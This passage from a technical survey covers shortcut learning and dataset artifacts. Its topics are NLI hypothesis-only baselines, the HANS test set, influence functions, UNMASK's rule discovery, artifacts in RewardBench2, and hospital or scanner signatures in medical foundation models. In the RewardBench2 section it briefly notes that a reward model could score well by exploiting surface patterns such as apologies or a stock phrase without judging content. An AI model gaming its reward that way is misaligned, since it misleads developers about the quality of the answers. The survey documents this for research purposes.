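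The problem is that some wording appears more often with one label than with others. This doesn't make any label wrong, since pets on a couch do contradict dogs running through a field.

### Classifiers that never saw the premise

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues' classifier labelled 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypotheses alone. It scored 54% on MultiNLI, where always giving the most common label would have scored 35%.

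The researchers trained a new classifier on the hypotheses alone, so these scores are evidence of artifacts in the dataset. A model that receives both sentences could still classify them by comparing their meanings, without using the artifacts.

The split into easy and hard items comes closer to testing the models themselves. DIIN, the best of three leading models at the time, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones, which are the items the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. On MultiNLI, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on artifacts. However, a model that merely copied the hypothesis-only classifier would score 0% on the hard items, so DIIN must have made considerable use of the premise or of artifacts that the classifier missed. The hard items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

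Deleting the easy items from the training data doesn't solve the problem. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so its presence now predicts that the label is not contradiction.

Researchers still use hypothesis-only classifiers, partly to correct other models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one to find training examples whose label is predictable from the hypothesis, and gives those examples less weight. Its hypothesis-only model was most confident about contradictions, where the most predictive words were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Training the main model without the correction lowered its accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points, so a developer could hardly tell from held-out scores whether the correction had been used.

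### A test set where word overlap gives the wrong answer

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested trained models for the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. MultiNLI's training set encourages this shortcut, with 2,158 examples that fit it and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could learn a second shortcut for them and keep the first.

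The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". The two premises contain the same words, so a model that only checks for word overlap will predict "entailment" for both.

McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each to make the HANS test set. Every example has complete word overlap, but relying on that overlap gives the right answer in only half of them. Some templates use narrower versions of this shortcut. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the whole clause "the artist slept" without implying it.

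"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which had scored 84% on the held-out test. All four were nearly always right when word overlap between the premise and hypothesis suggested the right answer. When overlap suggested the wrong answer, they scored below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

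HANS diagnoses the original model because it tests it without retraining. The same network that did well on MultiNLI receives inputs on which the confound and the intended signal disagree. The result could still have another explanation, such as sentences that are too odd or difficult, so McCoy and colleagues gave a sample to crowd workers, who averaged 76% accuracy. The workers did about equally well when the right answer was entailment (75%) and when it wasn't (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't push people towards "entailment".

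BERT also probably encoded the information it needed. Earlier research had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that training on MultiNLI erased this ability. A probe that recovered each sentence's subject from BERT's activations might therefore have reassured an analyst, although BERT did not use this information in the swapped sentences.

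They then added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. The retrained BERT did very well on HANS, but its accuracy on MultiNLI rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so held-out accuracy barely differed between the model that failed HANS and the one that passed.

BERT may also have learned new shortcuts from the retraining. When the researchers left out the passive sentences that entail their hypotheses but kept the ones that don't, BERT scored 0% on the kind they had left out. It had probably learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

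### Influence rankings and word overlap

HANS compares whole groups of examples, so it can't show what lies behind a single prediction, least of all a correct one. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, approached this with influence rankings. For training example i and test case t, the influence is

Iᵢ = ∇L(t) · H⁻¹ ∇L(i),

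where L(i) is the model's error on the training example, L(t) is its error on the test case if its own answer counts as correct, and ∇ is the rate at which each error changes with the model's weights. H is a matrix that describes how the average training error curves as the weights change. A positive score means that removing the training example should make the model less confident in its answer, and a negative score means the opposite.

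Influence estimates are mathematically guaranteed to be accurate only for models much simpler than BERT, so Han and colleagues checked them by retraining. Removing the 10% of training examples with the highest positive influence lowered BERT's average confidence by 11.6%, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it.

"Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions" (Han et al., 2020) describes a BERT model trained on 10,000 examples from MultiNLI. The training examples were ranked by their influence on the model's predictions for 30 test cases from HANS. In one case, BERT correctly answered that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". A saliency map would show the overlap between these sentences poorly because it scores each word separately. The influence ranking was easier to interpret. One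 of the most supportive training examples had "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis, and another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Neither had much to do with managers or passive sentences, but both had high word overlap, so BERT may have relied on overlap to reach the correct answer.

To measure this across test cases, Han and colleagues plotted each training example's word overlap against its influence and fitted a parabola. If overlap is highest among the examples that most support or most oppose a prediction, the curve is U-shaped and its quadratic coefficient is positive.

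| Test cases | Average coefficient for overlap (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|
| HANS, BERT answers "entailment" | 3.28 |
| HANS, BERT answers "not entailment" | 3.30 |
| Ordinary MultiNLI examples | 0.65 |

The first two rows show something that accuracy on HANS had not. BERT seems to have registered the overlap even when it avoided the overlap shortcut and answered "not entailment", because the most influential examples still had high overlap. When the researchers added "not" to the hypotheses of entailed pairs, the coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53, and the coefficient for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27. They interpret this as two artifacts competing within one prediction.

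Han and colleagues conclude from the last row that BERT relies less on overlap in ordinary text. But every HANS example has complete overlap, and training examples that resemble a test case are likely to influence the model's prediction for it. The U shape could therefore reflect this resemblance, and the curve for ordinary examples would be flatter because they overlap less. They also say that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model used it. The method is also slow. Ranking the 10,000 examples for one test case took about ten minutes on a graphics card, and the full training set has 393,000.

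### Words that matter in only one dataset

Researchers used HANS and the influence rankings to check for shortcuts they already suspected. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, searched for shortcuts without specifying them in advance. They studied BERT models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Such a model might learn, for example, that "Spielberg" means a good review, because the name appears mostly in positive reviews in the training data.

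Their method has three steps. They first ranked words by BERT's attention scores, which measure how strongly each word feeds into the summary that BERT uses for its decision. The top-ranked words were a mixture of real sentiment words and shortcuts. They then repeated the ranking on reviews of something else and kept the words that ranked high in only one dataset. This step removes words like "great", which matters in reviews of both films and restaurants, and keeps words like "Spielberg", which matters only for films. However, it might also keep "ambitious", which is a real compliment to a film. In the last step, they therefore replaced each remaining word with near-synonyms and kept the word if the model's accuracy changed. In one review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive.

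Crowd workers judged whether each of the top 50 words after each step determined the sentiment of the sentences around it. The researchers counted the words that did not as true shortcuts, and the table gives their share.

| Reviews | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

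The search found words that someone writing a test set like HANS would be unlikely to think of, including "pancakes" for Yelp and brand names such as Cuisinart and Pyrex for kitchen products. The last step, a behavioral test, produced the largest improvement for films and Yelp. Attention mainly supplied the list of candidate words, and integrated gradients did this about as well.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on biographies in which other researchers had strengthened the link between gender and occupation, and it found 9 of the 12 gendered words. The shortcuts in ordinary reviews had less effect. Masking them in the kitchen reviews used to train a model raised its accuracy on film reviews only from 71.5% to 72.8%.

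Like an external test, the comparison between datasets misses any artifact that the datasets share. "No" is typical of contradictions in both SNLI and MultiNLI, so it would rank high in both and look like part of the intended signal. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) instead compares which words lie closest to each other in a language model's internal representation before and after training on the task. A shortcut word tends to move closer to words that genuinely indicate the label. This change shows what the model has learned to encode, but not whether it relies on the word.

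### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the search for artifacts and the test of whether a classifier relies on them. For MultiNLI, the process had five steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o received 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. This gave 625 candidate rules.
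2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description, and GPT-4o corrected faulty rules. After the removal of duplicates and rules that still failed, 172 remained.
3. The researchers ran every rule on the examples and tested its correlation with each label. A rule had to pass in one part of the data and again in a separate part. They grouped rules that tended to apply to the same examples and selected the ten best.
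4. They ran the trained classifier on examples where a rule applied but the label it predicts was wrong. All ten rules passed this screen, which means that the classifier gave the wrong label more often when the rule applied than when it didn't.
5. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The rule's own code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B checked the label without knowing what it was supposed to be. A rule counted as confirmed if the edits lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

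Step 3 measures correlation with an odds ratio. Suppose there are 100 examples of each label. Judging by the paper's figures, about 32 of the 100 contradictions and about 28 of the 200 other examples have a negation in the hypothesis. The odds of contradiction are then 32 to 28 with a negation and 68 to 172 without one. The ratio of these odds is about 2.9, and the paper reports 2.86. Its introduction gives this number for the word "never", but its results give it for a rule covering 21 negation words, including "never". The odds ratio alone doesn't show that a model uses the pattern.

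#### Results for BERT and RoBERTa

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining. These are five of the ten:

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Average change in probability | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Confirmed | Confirmed |
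| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

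The researchers could not confirm the rule with the highest odds ratio for either model. They take this as a sign that models don't necessarily rely on a strong correlation. This is weak evidence, because they had only 27 edited examples for that rule. They calculated that a test of that size would detect an effect like the one they measured only about a third of the time. The average drop for this rule was also larger than for two of the rules they confirmed for BERT.

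The three rules that failed only for RoBERTa are a clearer example. Both models learned from the same data, so the odds ratios are identical, yet BERT responded to the edits, while RoBERTa's results changed by less than 3 points on average.

The edits are less precise than swapping a marker on an X-ray. When several patterns occurred in one example, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on what each contributes. The classifiers had also trained on the original sentences and may have been less confident about any new wording. This probably isn't the main reason for the measured changes, since the edits for the fourth rule in the table had almost no effect on RoBERTa. In an audit of 50 edited pairs, a human reviewer found that the original label no longer clearly applied to five, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". Softening a contradiction should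 lower the predicted probability of that label even in a model without shortcuts.

On the HANS examples that test the broad version of the overlap shortcut and where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the same study's BERT models averaged 9.5% accuracy and its RoBERTa models 80.5%. UNMASK still confirmed all three of its overlap rules for both. These results are compatible because overlap can make RoBERTa more likely to answer "entailment" without usually determining its answer.

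#### Sentiment and toxicity

For sentiment, UNMASK found rules with high odds ratios but confirmed none. It tested five rules on short film reviews from SST-2 and eight on longer ones from IMDB, using one BERT model per dataset. The rules were lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and removing the words while preserving the sentiment changed the predictions by less than 1 point on average.

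Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because sentiment words are part of the intended signal. However, the result doesn't show that BERT ignores these words, since a typical IMDB review has over 200 words and the rest of the text can still convey the sentiment after "terrible" is gone. When the researchers instead erased the directions in BERT's activations that correspond to the rules, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. They think this destroyed much of what the model encodes about sentiment in general. An analyst who ran only that internal test could have concluded that BERT depends on a few particular words.

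They also applied UNMASK to classifiers that detect toxic comments and confirmed all ten rules. Six involved group names, such as "black" or "Muslim", which are a plausible confound because a comment can mention a group without being toxic. But the rule with the largest effect, a drop of about 67 points, was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a confirmed rule is not necessarily a confound.

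### Data written by and for large language models

Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't remove annotation artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on three datasets written by language models, and the classifiers did much better than always giving the most common label. Classifiers trained on one language model's data also did much better on data from the other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar artifacts. If so, testing a classifier on data from a second language model may not expose a shortcut it learned from the first model's data.

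Artifacts also occur in the preference data that developers use for reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its training. Each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a reward-model benchmark, for surface patterns that predict which answer people preferred.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Answers with the pattern tend to be | Odds ratio |
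|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.83 |

A reward model could use such patterns to score well on the benchmark without judging the content of the answers. But some of the patterns may be part of the intended signal. An apology often comes with a refusal, which is sometimes the right response to a dangerous request. The phrase about solving a problem step by step could instead be a habit of whichever model wrote many of the preferred answers, much like a site signature. In another part of the benchmark, which tests how precisely answers follow instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical filter.

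Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the discovery and validation steps on this benchmark. They didn't test a reward model, so their findings are about the data, like the hypothesis-only results of 2018. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment with missing nouns provides at least some behavioral evidence about large language models themselves.

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for such cues inside a language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution that a model may not use a feature even if that feature predicts a property well.

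Changing the feature and measuring the effect is a better test, but an SAE only approximates the activations, so replacing them with its reconstruction can change the output even if nobody has altered a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe avoiding this by adding only the intended change to the original activations. The edited activations are h + D(z′ − z), where h is the original activations, D is the dictionary, and z and z′ are the feature strengths before and after the edit. These edited activations may still be unlike any that occur naturally. Sparse feature circuits, which trace how features affect one another and the output, account for the approximation error in a similar way.

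## Probing released models for scanner, site and batch

Many medical researchers now download a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of data, rather than train a network from scratch. They keep its weights frozen and train a small classifier on its activations. If those activations encode the hospital, every classifier built on them can use it as a shortcut. Researchers have run probes on released models of brain scans, tissue slides and single cells, and the probes usually recover the site or batch easily. It is much harder to establish where that information comes from and whether anything uses it.

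### Brain scans and two controls

In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) probed three versions of a network for three-dimensional brain scans. Its developers had pretrained one version on about 41,000 MRI scans and another on CT scans, and the third had random weights. Rahbar ran all three on scans of 546 people at six sites from ABIDE-I, a public collection for autism research. At each of five depths in the network, Rahbar averaged the activations over the whole scan, trained a linear classifier on 70% of the people and tested it on the rest.

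The score corrects for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the individual categories, and someone who guesses among K categories gets 1/K on average. The score is

d = max(0, (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)),

so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. With six sites, a balanced accuracy of 95.7% gives (0.957 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.948. Age is a number and not a category, so its score is R², the share of the variation in age that the probe explains.

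At the deepest layer of the network pretrained on brain scans, the site probe scored 0.948. The probes for sex, age and autism diagnosis never scored above 0.41 at any depth in any of the three networks. Taken alone, these results suggest that pretraining taught the network to recognise scanners.

Two controls changed that conclusion. Rahbar ran the same probe on the untrained network, and then directly on the scans, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points.

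| What the probe received | Site score |
|---|---|
| Deepest layer, pretrained on brain MRI | 0.948 |
| Deepest layer, pretrained on CT | 0.926 |
| Deepest layer, untrained | 0.956 |
| Shrunken raw scan | 0.95 |

The untrained network and the shrunken scans show that predicting site here required neither pretraining nor a network. The shrunken scans gave only 0.33 for sex and 0.07 for age, so the sites differ in coarse properties of the image that have little to do with anatomy. Rahbar did little preprocessing, leaving the skull in place and uneven brightness uncorrected, so such differences could easily have remained.

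The raw-scan score comes from a single split of 331 people, and the choice of split can change a site score by 0.03 to 0.05, so the small differences in the table mean little. The scores were also similar in other tests. On six different sites from a second cohort, the two pretrained networks scored 0.87 and 0.79 and the untrained one scored 0.88. Untrained networks of two other designs averaged 0.92 and 0.99 on the first cohort. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the activations left at least 95% of the site score, although unrecorded differences between people, such as how much they moved in the scanner, may still contribute to it.

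The controls show that the site signal is in the scans and the networks keep it, so someone has to remove it deliberately. If pretraining had created the signal, cleaner training data might have prevented it. Rahbar tested only two pretrained networks of one design, so pretraining may add site information in other networks.

Rahbar also looked for clinical targets on which pretraining helped. On a single split, a pretrained network beat the untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons. The largest gap was for autism diagnosis at an early layer, where the pretrained network scored 0.241 and the untrained one 0.084. Over 50 splits, that gap shrank to 0.023, and a pretrained network still led by at least 0.05 in only one of the 30 comparisons. A researcher who ran one split could therefore have reported an advantage that wasn't there. However, all the networks predicted the clinical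 targets weakly, so the comparison might also have missed a real advantage.

### When site and diagnosis coincide

Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, studied BrainLM and SwiFT, two models pretrained on functional MRI, which records brain activity over time. They used scans from ADHD-200, a collection from nine sites. A linear classifier on BrainLM's activations identified the site 94.3% of the time and the diagnosis 66.7% of the time. For SwiFT, the figures were 89.5% and 71.1%. One site in Peking supplied three batches of scans from identical scanners with identical settings, but the third batch formed its own cluster, so recording the scanner model would not have been enough to identify every batch.

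These accuracies don't show that pretraining put information about the site into the activations. When Rahbar probed raw functional MRI data, in the form of correlations between brain regions, the site score was 0.81. After the data passed through five random layers, the site score was still 0.36, while the age score had fallen from 0.51 to zero.

Tao and colleagues also tested how a diagnostic classifier behaves when site and diagnosis coincide. They trained classifiers on SwiFT's activations, using different selections of people from the first Peking batch and a site called KKI.

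| People in the data | What the classifier predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Peking, patients and healthy people | Diagnosis | 76.9% |
| KKI, patients and healthy people | Diagnosis | 72.0% |
| Both sites, patients and healthy people | Diagnosis | 60.8% |
| Healthy people from Peking, patients from KKI | Diagnosis, which is also the site | 100% |
| Healthy people from both sites | Site | 100% |

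Within one site, diagnoses based on the activations were right about three times in four. Signs of the disease therefore can't explain the perfect score in the fourth row, but the site can. The score is evidence that SwiFT's activations encode the site and that the new classifier, rather than SwiFT, uses it. A frozen foundation model makes no diagnosis, so whether a site signature becomes a shortcut depends on the labels and classifier added later.

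### Nearest neighbours in pathology models

Pathology foundation models turn a small patch of a tissue slide into a list of activations, and researchers can then find the other patches with the most similar lists. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) did this for ten released models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, using 2,000 patches from five medical centres and five organs. Each organ corresponds to one cancer type in the archive.

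Suppose a patch of breast tissue from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 5 | 1 |
| Colon | 3 | 1 |

The robustness index divides the number of a patch's neighbours that share its tissue by the number that share its hospital. If six share its tissue and eight share its hospital, the index is 6/8 = 0.75. De Jong and colleagues looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch and added up each count across patches before dividing. An index above 1 means that tissue affects which patches are neighbours more than the hospital does.

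All ten models encoded the medical centre strongly. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A linear classifier on Phikon-v2's activations identified the medical centre of 99.3% of the patches but the cancer type of only 83%.

To test whether this affected predictions, the researchers used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among its neighbours in the training data. Anyone can then list the training patches that voted for a wrong label. In the example, the neighbours vote six to four for breast, which is correct. If the training data contained no breast tissue from hospital A, the five neighbours in the top left cell would be missing, and the other five would vote four to one for colon. Three of those four wrong votes would come from hospital A.

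De Jong and colleagues counted such votes for breast and colon, the two tissues that all five centres had supplied. If the centre made no difference, one in five of the misleading patches would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for every model. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading patches came from the same centre.

This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it connects the site signature to particular wrong answers. But a nearest-neighbour classifier weights all activations equally, whereas a trained classifier might learn to ignore those that encode the hospital. The researchers also compared different pieces of tissue, rather than changing the hospital's traces in the same tissue.

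Scanning the same slide on several machines holds the tissue constant. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study that did this and found that changing the scanner shifted the models' predicted probabilities even when the AUC hardly changed. Such a shift could move a patient across a treatment cutoff, and a hospital that monitored only the AUC would not notice.

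### PathoROB and the robustness margin

The robustness index has since become part of a public benchmark, PathoROB, which Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. It covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The benchmark's version of the index ignores neighbours that match the patch in both tissue and hospital, or in neither, because they can't show which of the two matters more. It counts the neighbours with the same tissue from another hospital (SO) and those with other tissue from the same hospital (OS), and computes

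index = SO / (SO + OS).

The breast patch has one neighbour of the first kind and three of the second, so its index is 1/4 = 0.25. The scale now runs from 0 to 1, and values from the two versions aren't comparable.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes results for twenty models, which scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models with more training data tended to do better (rank correlation 0.69), but none was fully robust. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes an example from the research in which a model called a clearly malignant sample healthy because it came from a hospital that had supplied almost only healthy samples.

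Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a flaw in the index. If all of a patch's nearest neighbours come from the same hospital and show the same tissue, the patch has no SO or OS neighbours, and the index silently excludes it. On Camelyon, a set of lymph node patches with and without breast cancer, only 10% to 46% of the patches counted towards the index, depending on the model. Two models' scores could therefore be based on largely different patches.

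Their alternative gives every patch a score. For each patch, they search outward until they have found the five nearest SO patches and the five nearest OS patches, and average the distances to each group. The margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO),

where each d is an average distance. If the nearest breast patches from other hospitals are 0.3 away on average, and the nearest colon patches from hospital A are 0.2 away, the margin is (0.2 − 0.3) / (0.2 + 0.3) = −0.2. A negative margin means that, for this patch, sharing a hospital brings patches closer together than sharing a tissue does.

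The median margin on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across 20 pathology models and was positive for 13. Even Virchow2, which tied for the highest median, had a margin of zero or below on about 13% of patches, compared with 99% for Hibou-L, the lowest-scoring model.

Grisi and colleagues also ran nearest-neighbour probes. In every model, the probes could both tell tumour from normal tissue (balanced accuracy 93% to 99%) and identify the medical centre (91% to 100%). Knowing only that a model encoded the centre would therefore not have helped a buyer choose between models. The exact accuracy was more useful, because models from which the centre was easier to recover had lower margins (rank correlation −0.94).

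DINOv2-B, a model pretrained on everyday photographs, served as a comparison. A probe on its activations identified the centre with a balanced accuracy of 91%. Like Rahbar's untrained network, DINOv2-B had not been trained on pathology slides, so much of the site signature must be easy to detect in the images. However, probes on several pathology models reached nearly 100%, which suggests that pretraining on slides can make the centre easier to identify. The comparison is imprecise because DINOv2-B differs from the pathology models in more than its training images.

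#### Predicting which models will lead to shortcuts

Grisi and colleagues then tested whether the margin predicts how much a classifier uses centre information. They trained linear classifiers on each model's activations, steadily strengthening the correlation between centre and label in the training data until the centre predicted the label perfectly. They measured how much of its above-chance performance each classifier lost as the correlation grew.

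Classifiers built on models with higher margins lost less performance. Across three datasets, the rank correlation between margin and retained performance was 0.88 to 0.93 for centres included in training. The correlation was lower for centres left out of training, at 0.64 to 0.85, probably because other differences between hospitals also affected performance there. These results link a measurement on frozen activations to the behaviour of classifiers trained later, which a single probe score for one model can't do.

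The older index predicted the losses at familiar centres about as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92, so the new margin's main advantage is that it shows which patches are vulnerable. Both measures require a record of each sample's centre, so neither can detect a confound that nobody recorded.

### Fine-tuning the site signature away

Developers have started to promote their models as robust. *HERO* (2026) reports that its pathology model, pretrained on about 575,000 slides, was the most robust to centre, scanner and stain of the models compared. Others have tried to repair existing models.

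In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), of the company Waiv, retrained ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. They illustrate the change with Phikon-v2 on slides from five Dutch centres that they had not used for the retraining. They clustered the patches by their activations alone and scored how well the clusters matched the known labels, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 a perfect match.

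| Clusters compared with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical centre | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Tumour or normal tissue | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The models also improved slightly at their intended work. Their average score on 63 whole-slide tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* points out that the preprint had no method section as of September 2026, so other researchers can't reproduce the procedure or check what data it used.

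That paper offers an open method called SPECTRA. It uses a public set of slides in which laboratories stained neighbouring slices of the same tissue in 13 ways and scanned each on seven machines. During training, the model receives a patch and has to find the same spot under a different stain or scanner, among 899 patches from other spots. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model can't find the match by recognising either and has to use the tissue.

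SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, by between 0.05 and 0.37. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. In a fairer test, the models had to find the matching spot among 256 candidates, using combinations with at least one stain or scanner left out of training. Their success rate rose from 75–98% to more than 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains. The spots had appeared in training, so this test shows robustness to new stains and scanners but not to new tissue.

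All seven models also improved on average across 38 slide classification tasks not used in training. Scanner and stain differences may have been lowering performance on these tasks, although extra training on tissue images could have helped for other reasons.

### Batch effects in maps of gene regulation

The output of an interpretability method can itself have a batch effect. scGPT and Geneformer are foundation models pretrained on gene activity in millions of single cells. Researchers have used the models' attention scores to map which transcription factors control which genes. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested what such maps contain.

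To check for technical traces, the study scored about 8,000 pairs of a transcription factor and a possible target gene in each tissue by how strongly their activity correlated across cells. Classifiers given features built from these pairs could identify which of two laboratory methods had produced the data, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.99, and which donor the data came from, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.96.

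The scores in this audit came from the gene activity data, not from either model's attention, so the audit resembles Rahbar's test on raw scans. It shows that the technical signal is available to any method that builds a map from such data, but not how much of that signal the attention maps of scGPT or Geneformer contain.

Kendiukhov's audit also compared how easily a classifier could identify the donor with how much the donors distorted the map, measured by recalculating the scores with each donor weighted equally. In lung tissue, the donor was easier to identify (AUC 0.94 to 0.96), yet the new scores barely differed from the old ones (correlation 0.997). In immune tissue, where the mix of donors was much less even, the donor was harder to identify (0.85 to 0.87), but more than half of the pairs changed substantially and 17% switched between a positive and a negative correlation. A probe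 alone would have wrongly suggested that donors distorted the lung map more than the immune map.

Geneformer's attention maps picked out known regulatory pairs with an AUC of 0.66. After Kendiukhov removed what could be predicted from simple properties of each gene, such as its average activity and variability, the AUC fell to 0.54, a loss of about 76% of the signal above chance. The same adjustment removed about 9% of the signal from ordinary correlations.

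Kendiukhov then switched off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, which vary widely in how well they match known gene regulation. Switching off the 50 best-matching heads did not significantly reduce how well the model's attention predicted which genes respond when another gene is silenced (AUC 0.704 before, 0.701 after). Switching off 20 random heads lowered the AUC to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. The heads that seemed to encode regulation were therefore not needed for this task, perhaps because other heads carry the same information.

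### Erasing the site directions

Removing site information from a model's activations can test whether a classifier uses it. If a diagnostic classifier relies on a site signature that causes errors at other sites, erasing the signature should improve its performance at unseen sites. If performance doesn't change, the classifier may not have been using the signature, or the removal may have been incomplete.

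Tao and colleagues applied ComBat, a standard correction that gives the activations the same average and spread at every site. For BrainLM, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the site fell from 94% to 29%. A nonlinear classifier still identified it 64% of the time, so the activations retained much of the site signature in a form the linear classifier couldn't detect. Diagnostic accuracy barely changed, but this is weak evidence about whether the diagnosis depended on the site. In pathology, Kömen and colleagues combined colour correction of the images with batch correction of the activations, but *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that performance still dropped between centres.

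Rahbar compared ComBat with iterative null-space projection. Each round of the projection trains a linear classifier to predict the site, finds the directions in the activations that the classifier uses, and sets the activations along those directions to zero. The next round repeats these steps to find any site information that remains. At the deepest layer, null-space projection lowered the linear site score from 0.94 to 0.07, and ComBat lowered it to 0.

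Rahbar then trained classifiers on all but one site and tested them on the remaining one. For predicting sex, balanced accuracy was 58.0% without removing the site signature, 61.6% with ComBat and 62.6% with projection. ComBat did better than projection for autism diagnosis, which was correlated with site, because it can preserve differences linked to the diagnosis while adjusting for site. Neither method produced a statistically significant improvement. The site signature may have done little harm, but the test could also easily have missed an effect because the deepest layer contained so little clinical information.

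Removal had a much larger effect on segmentation, the task of outlining each structure in the brain. Rahbar trained a segmentation decoder on the frozen network's activations for scans from two sites, then tested it on scans from other sites. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and reference outlines, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Directions erased | Dice score at unseen sites |
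|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Site directions, at the deepest layer only | 0.84 |
| Site directions, at all five depths | 0.18 |
| The same number of random directions, at all five depths | 0.83 |

The drop in score varied by brain structure. The score for cerebral white matter fell from 0.89 to 0.79, while the score for the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, fell from 0.83 to almost zero.

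This collapse doesn't prove that the decoder relied on the site, even though erasing random directions did no harm. The decoder had scored 0.84 at sites it had never seen, where a shortcut based on the two training sites should have failed. Rahbar concludes that the directions that carry site information also carry anatomical information. Some of the loss may also have come from the procedure itself, because Rahbar erased the directions after training the decoder, which then received activations unlike any it had learned from. Training a new decoder on the altered activations would show how much anatomical information was lost.

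## Experiments with planted confounds

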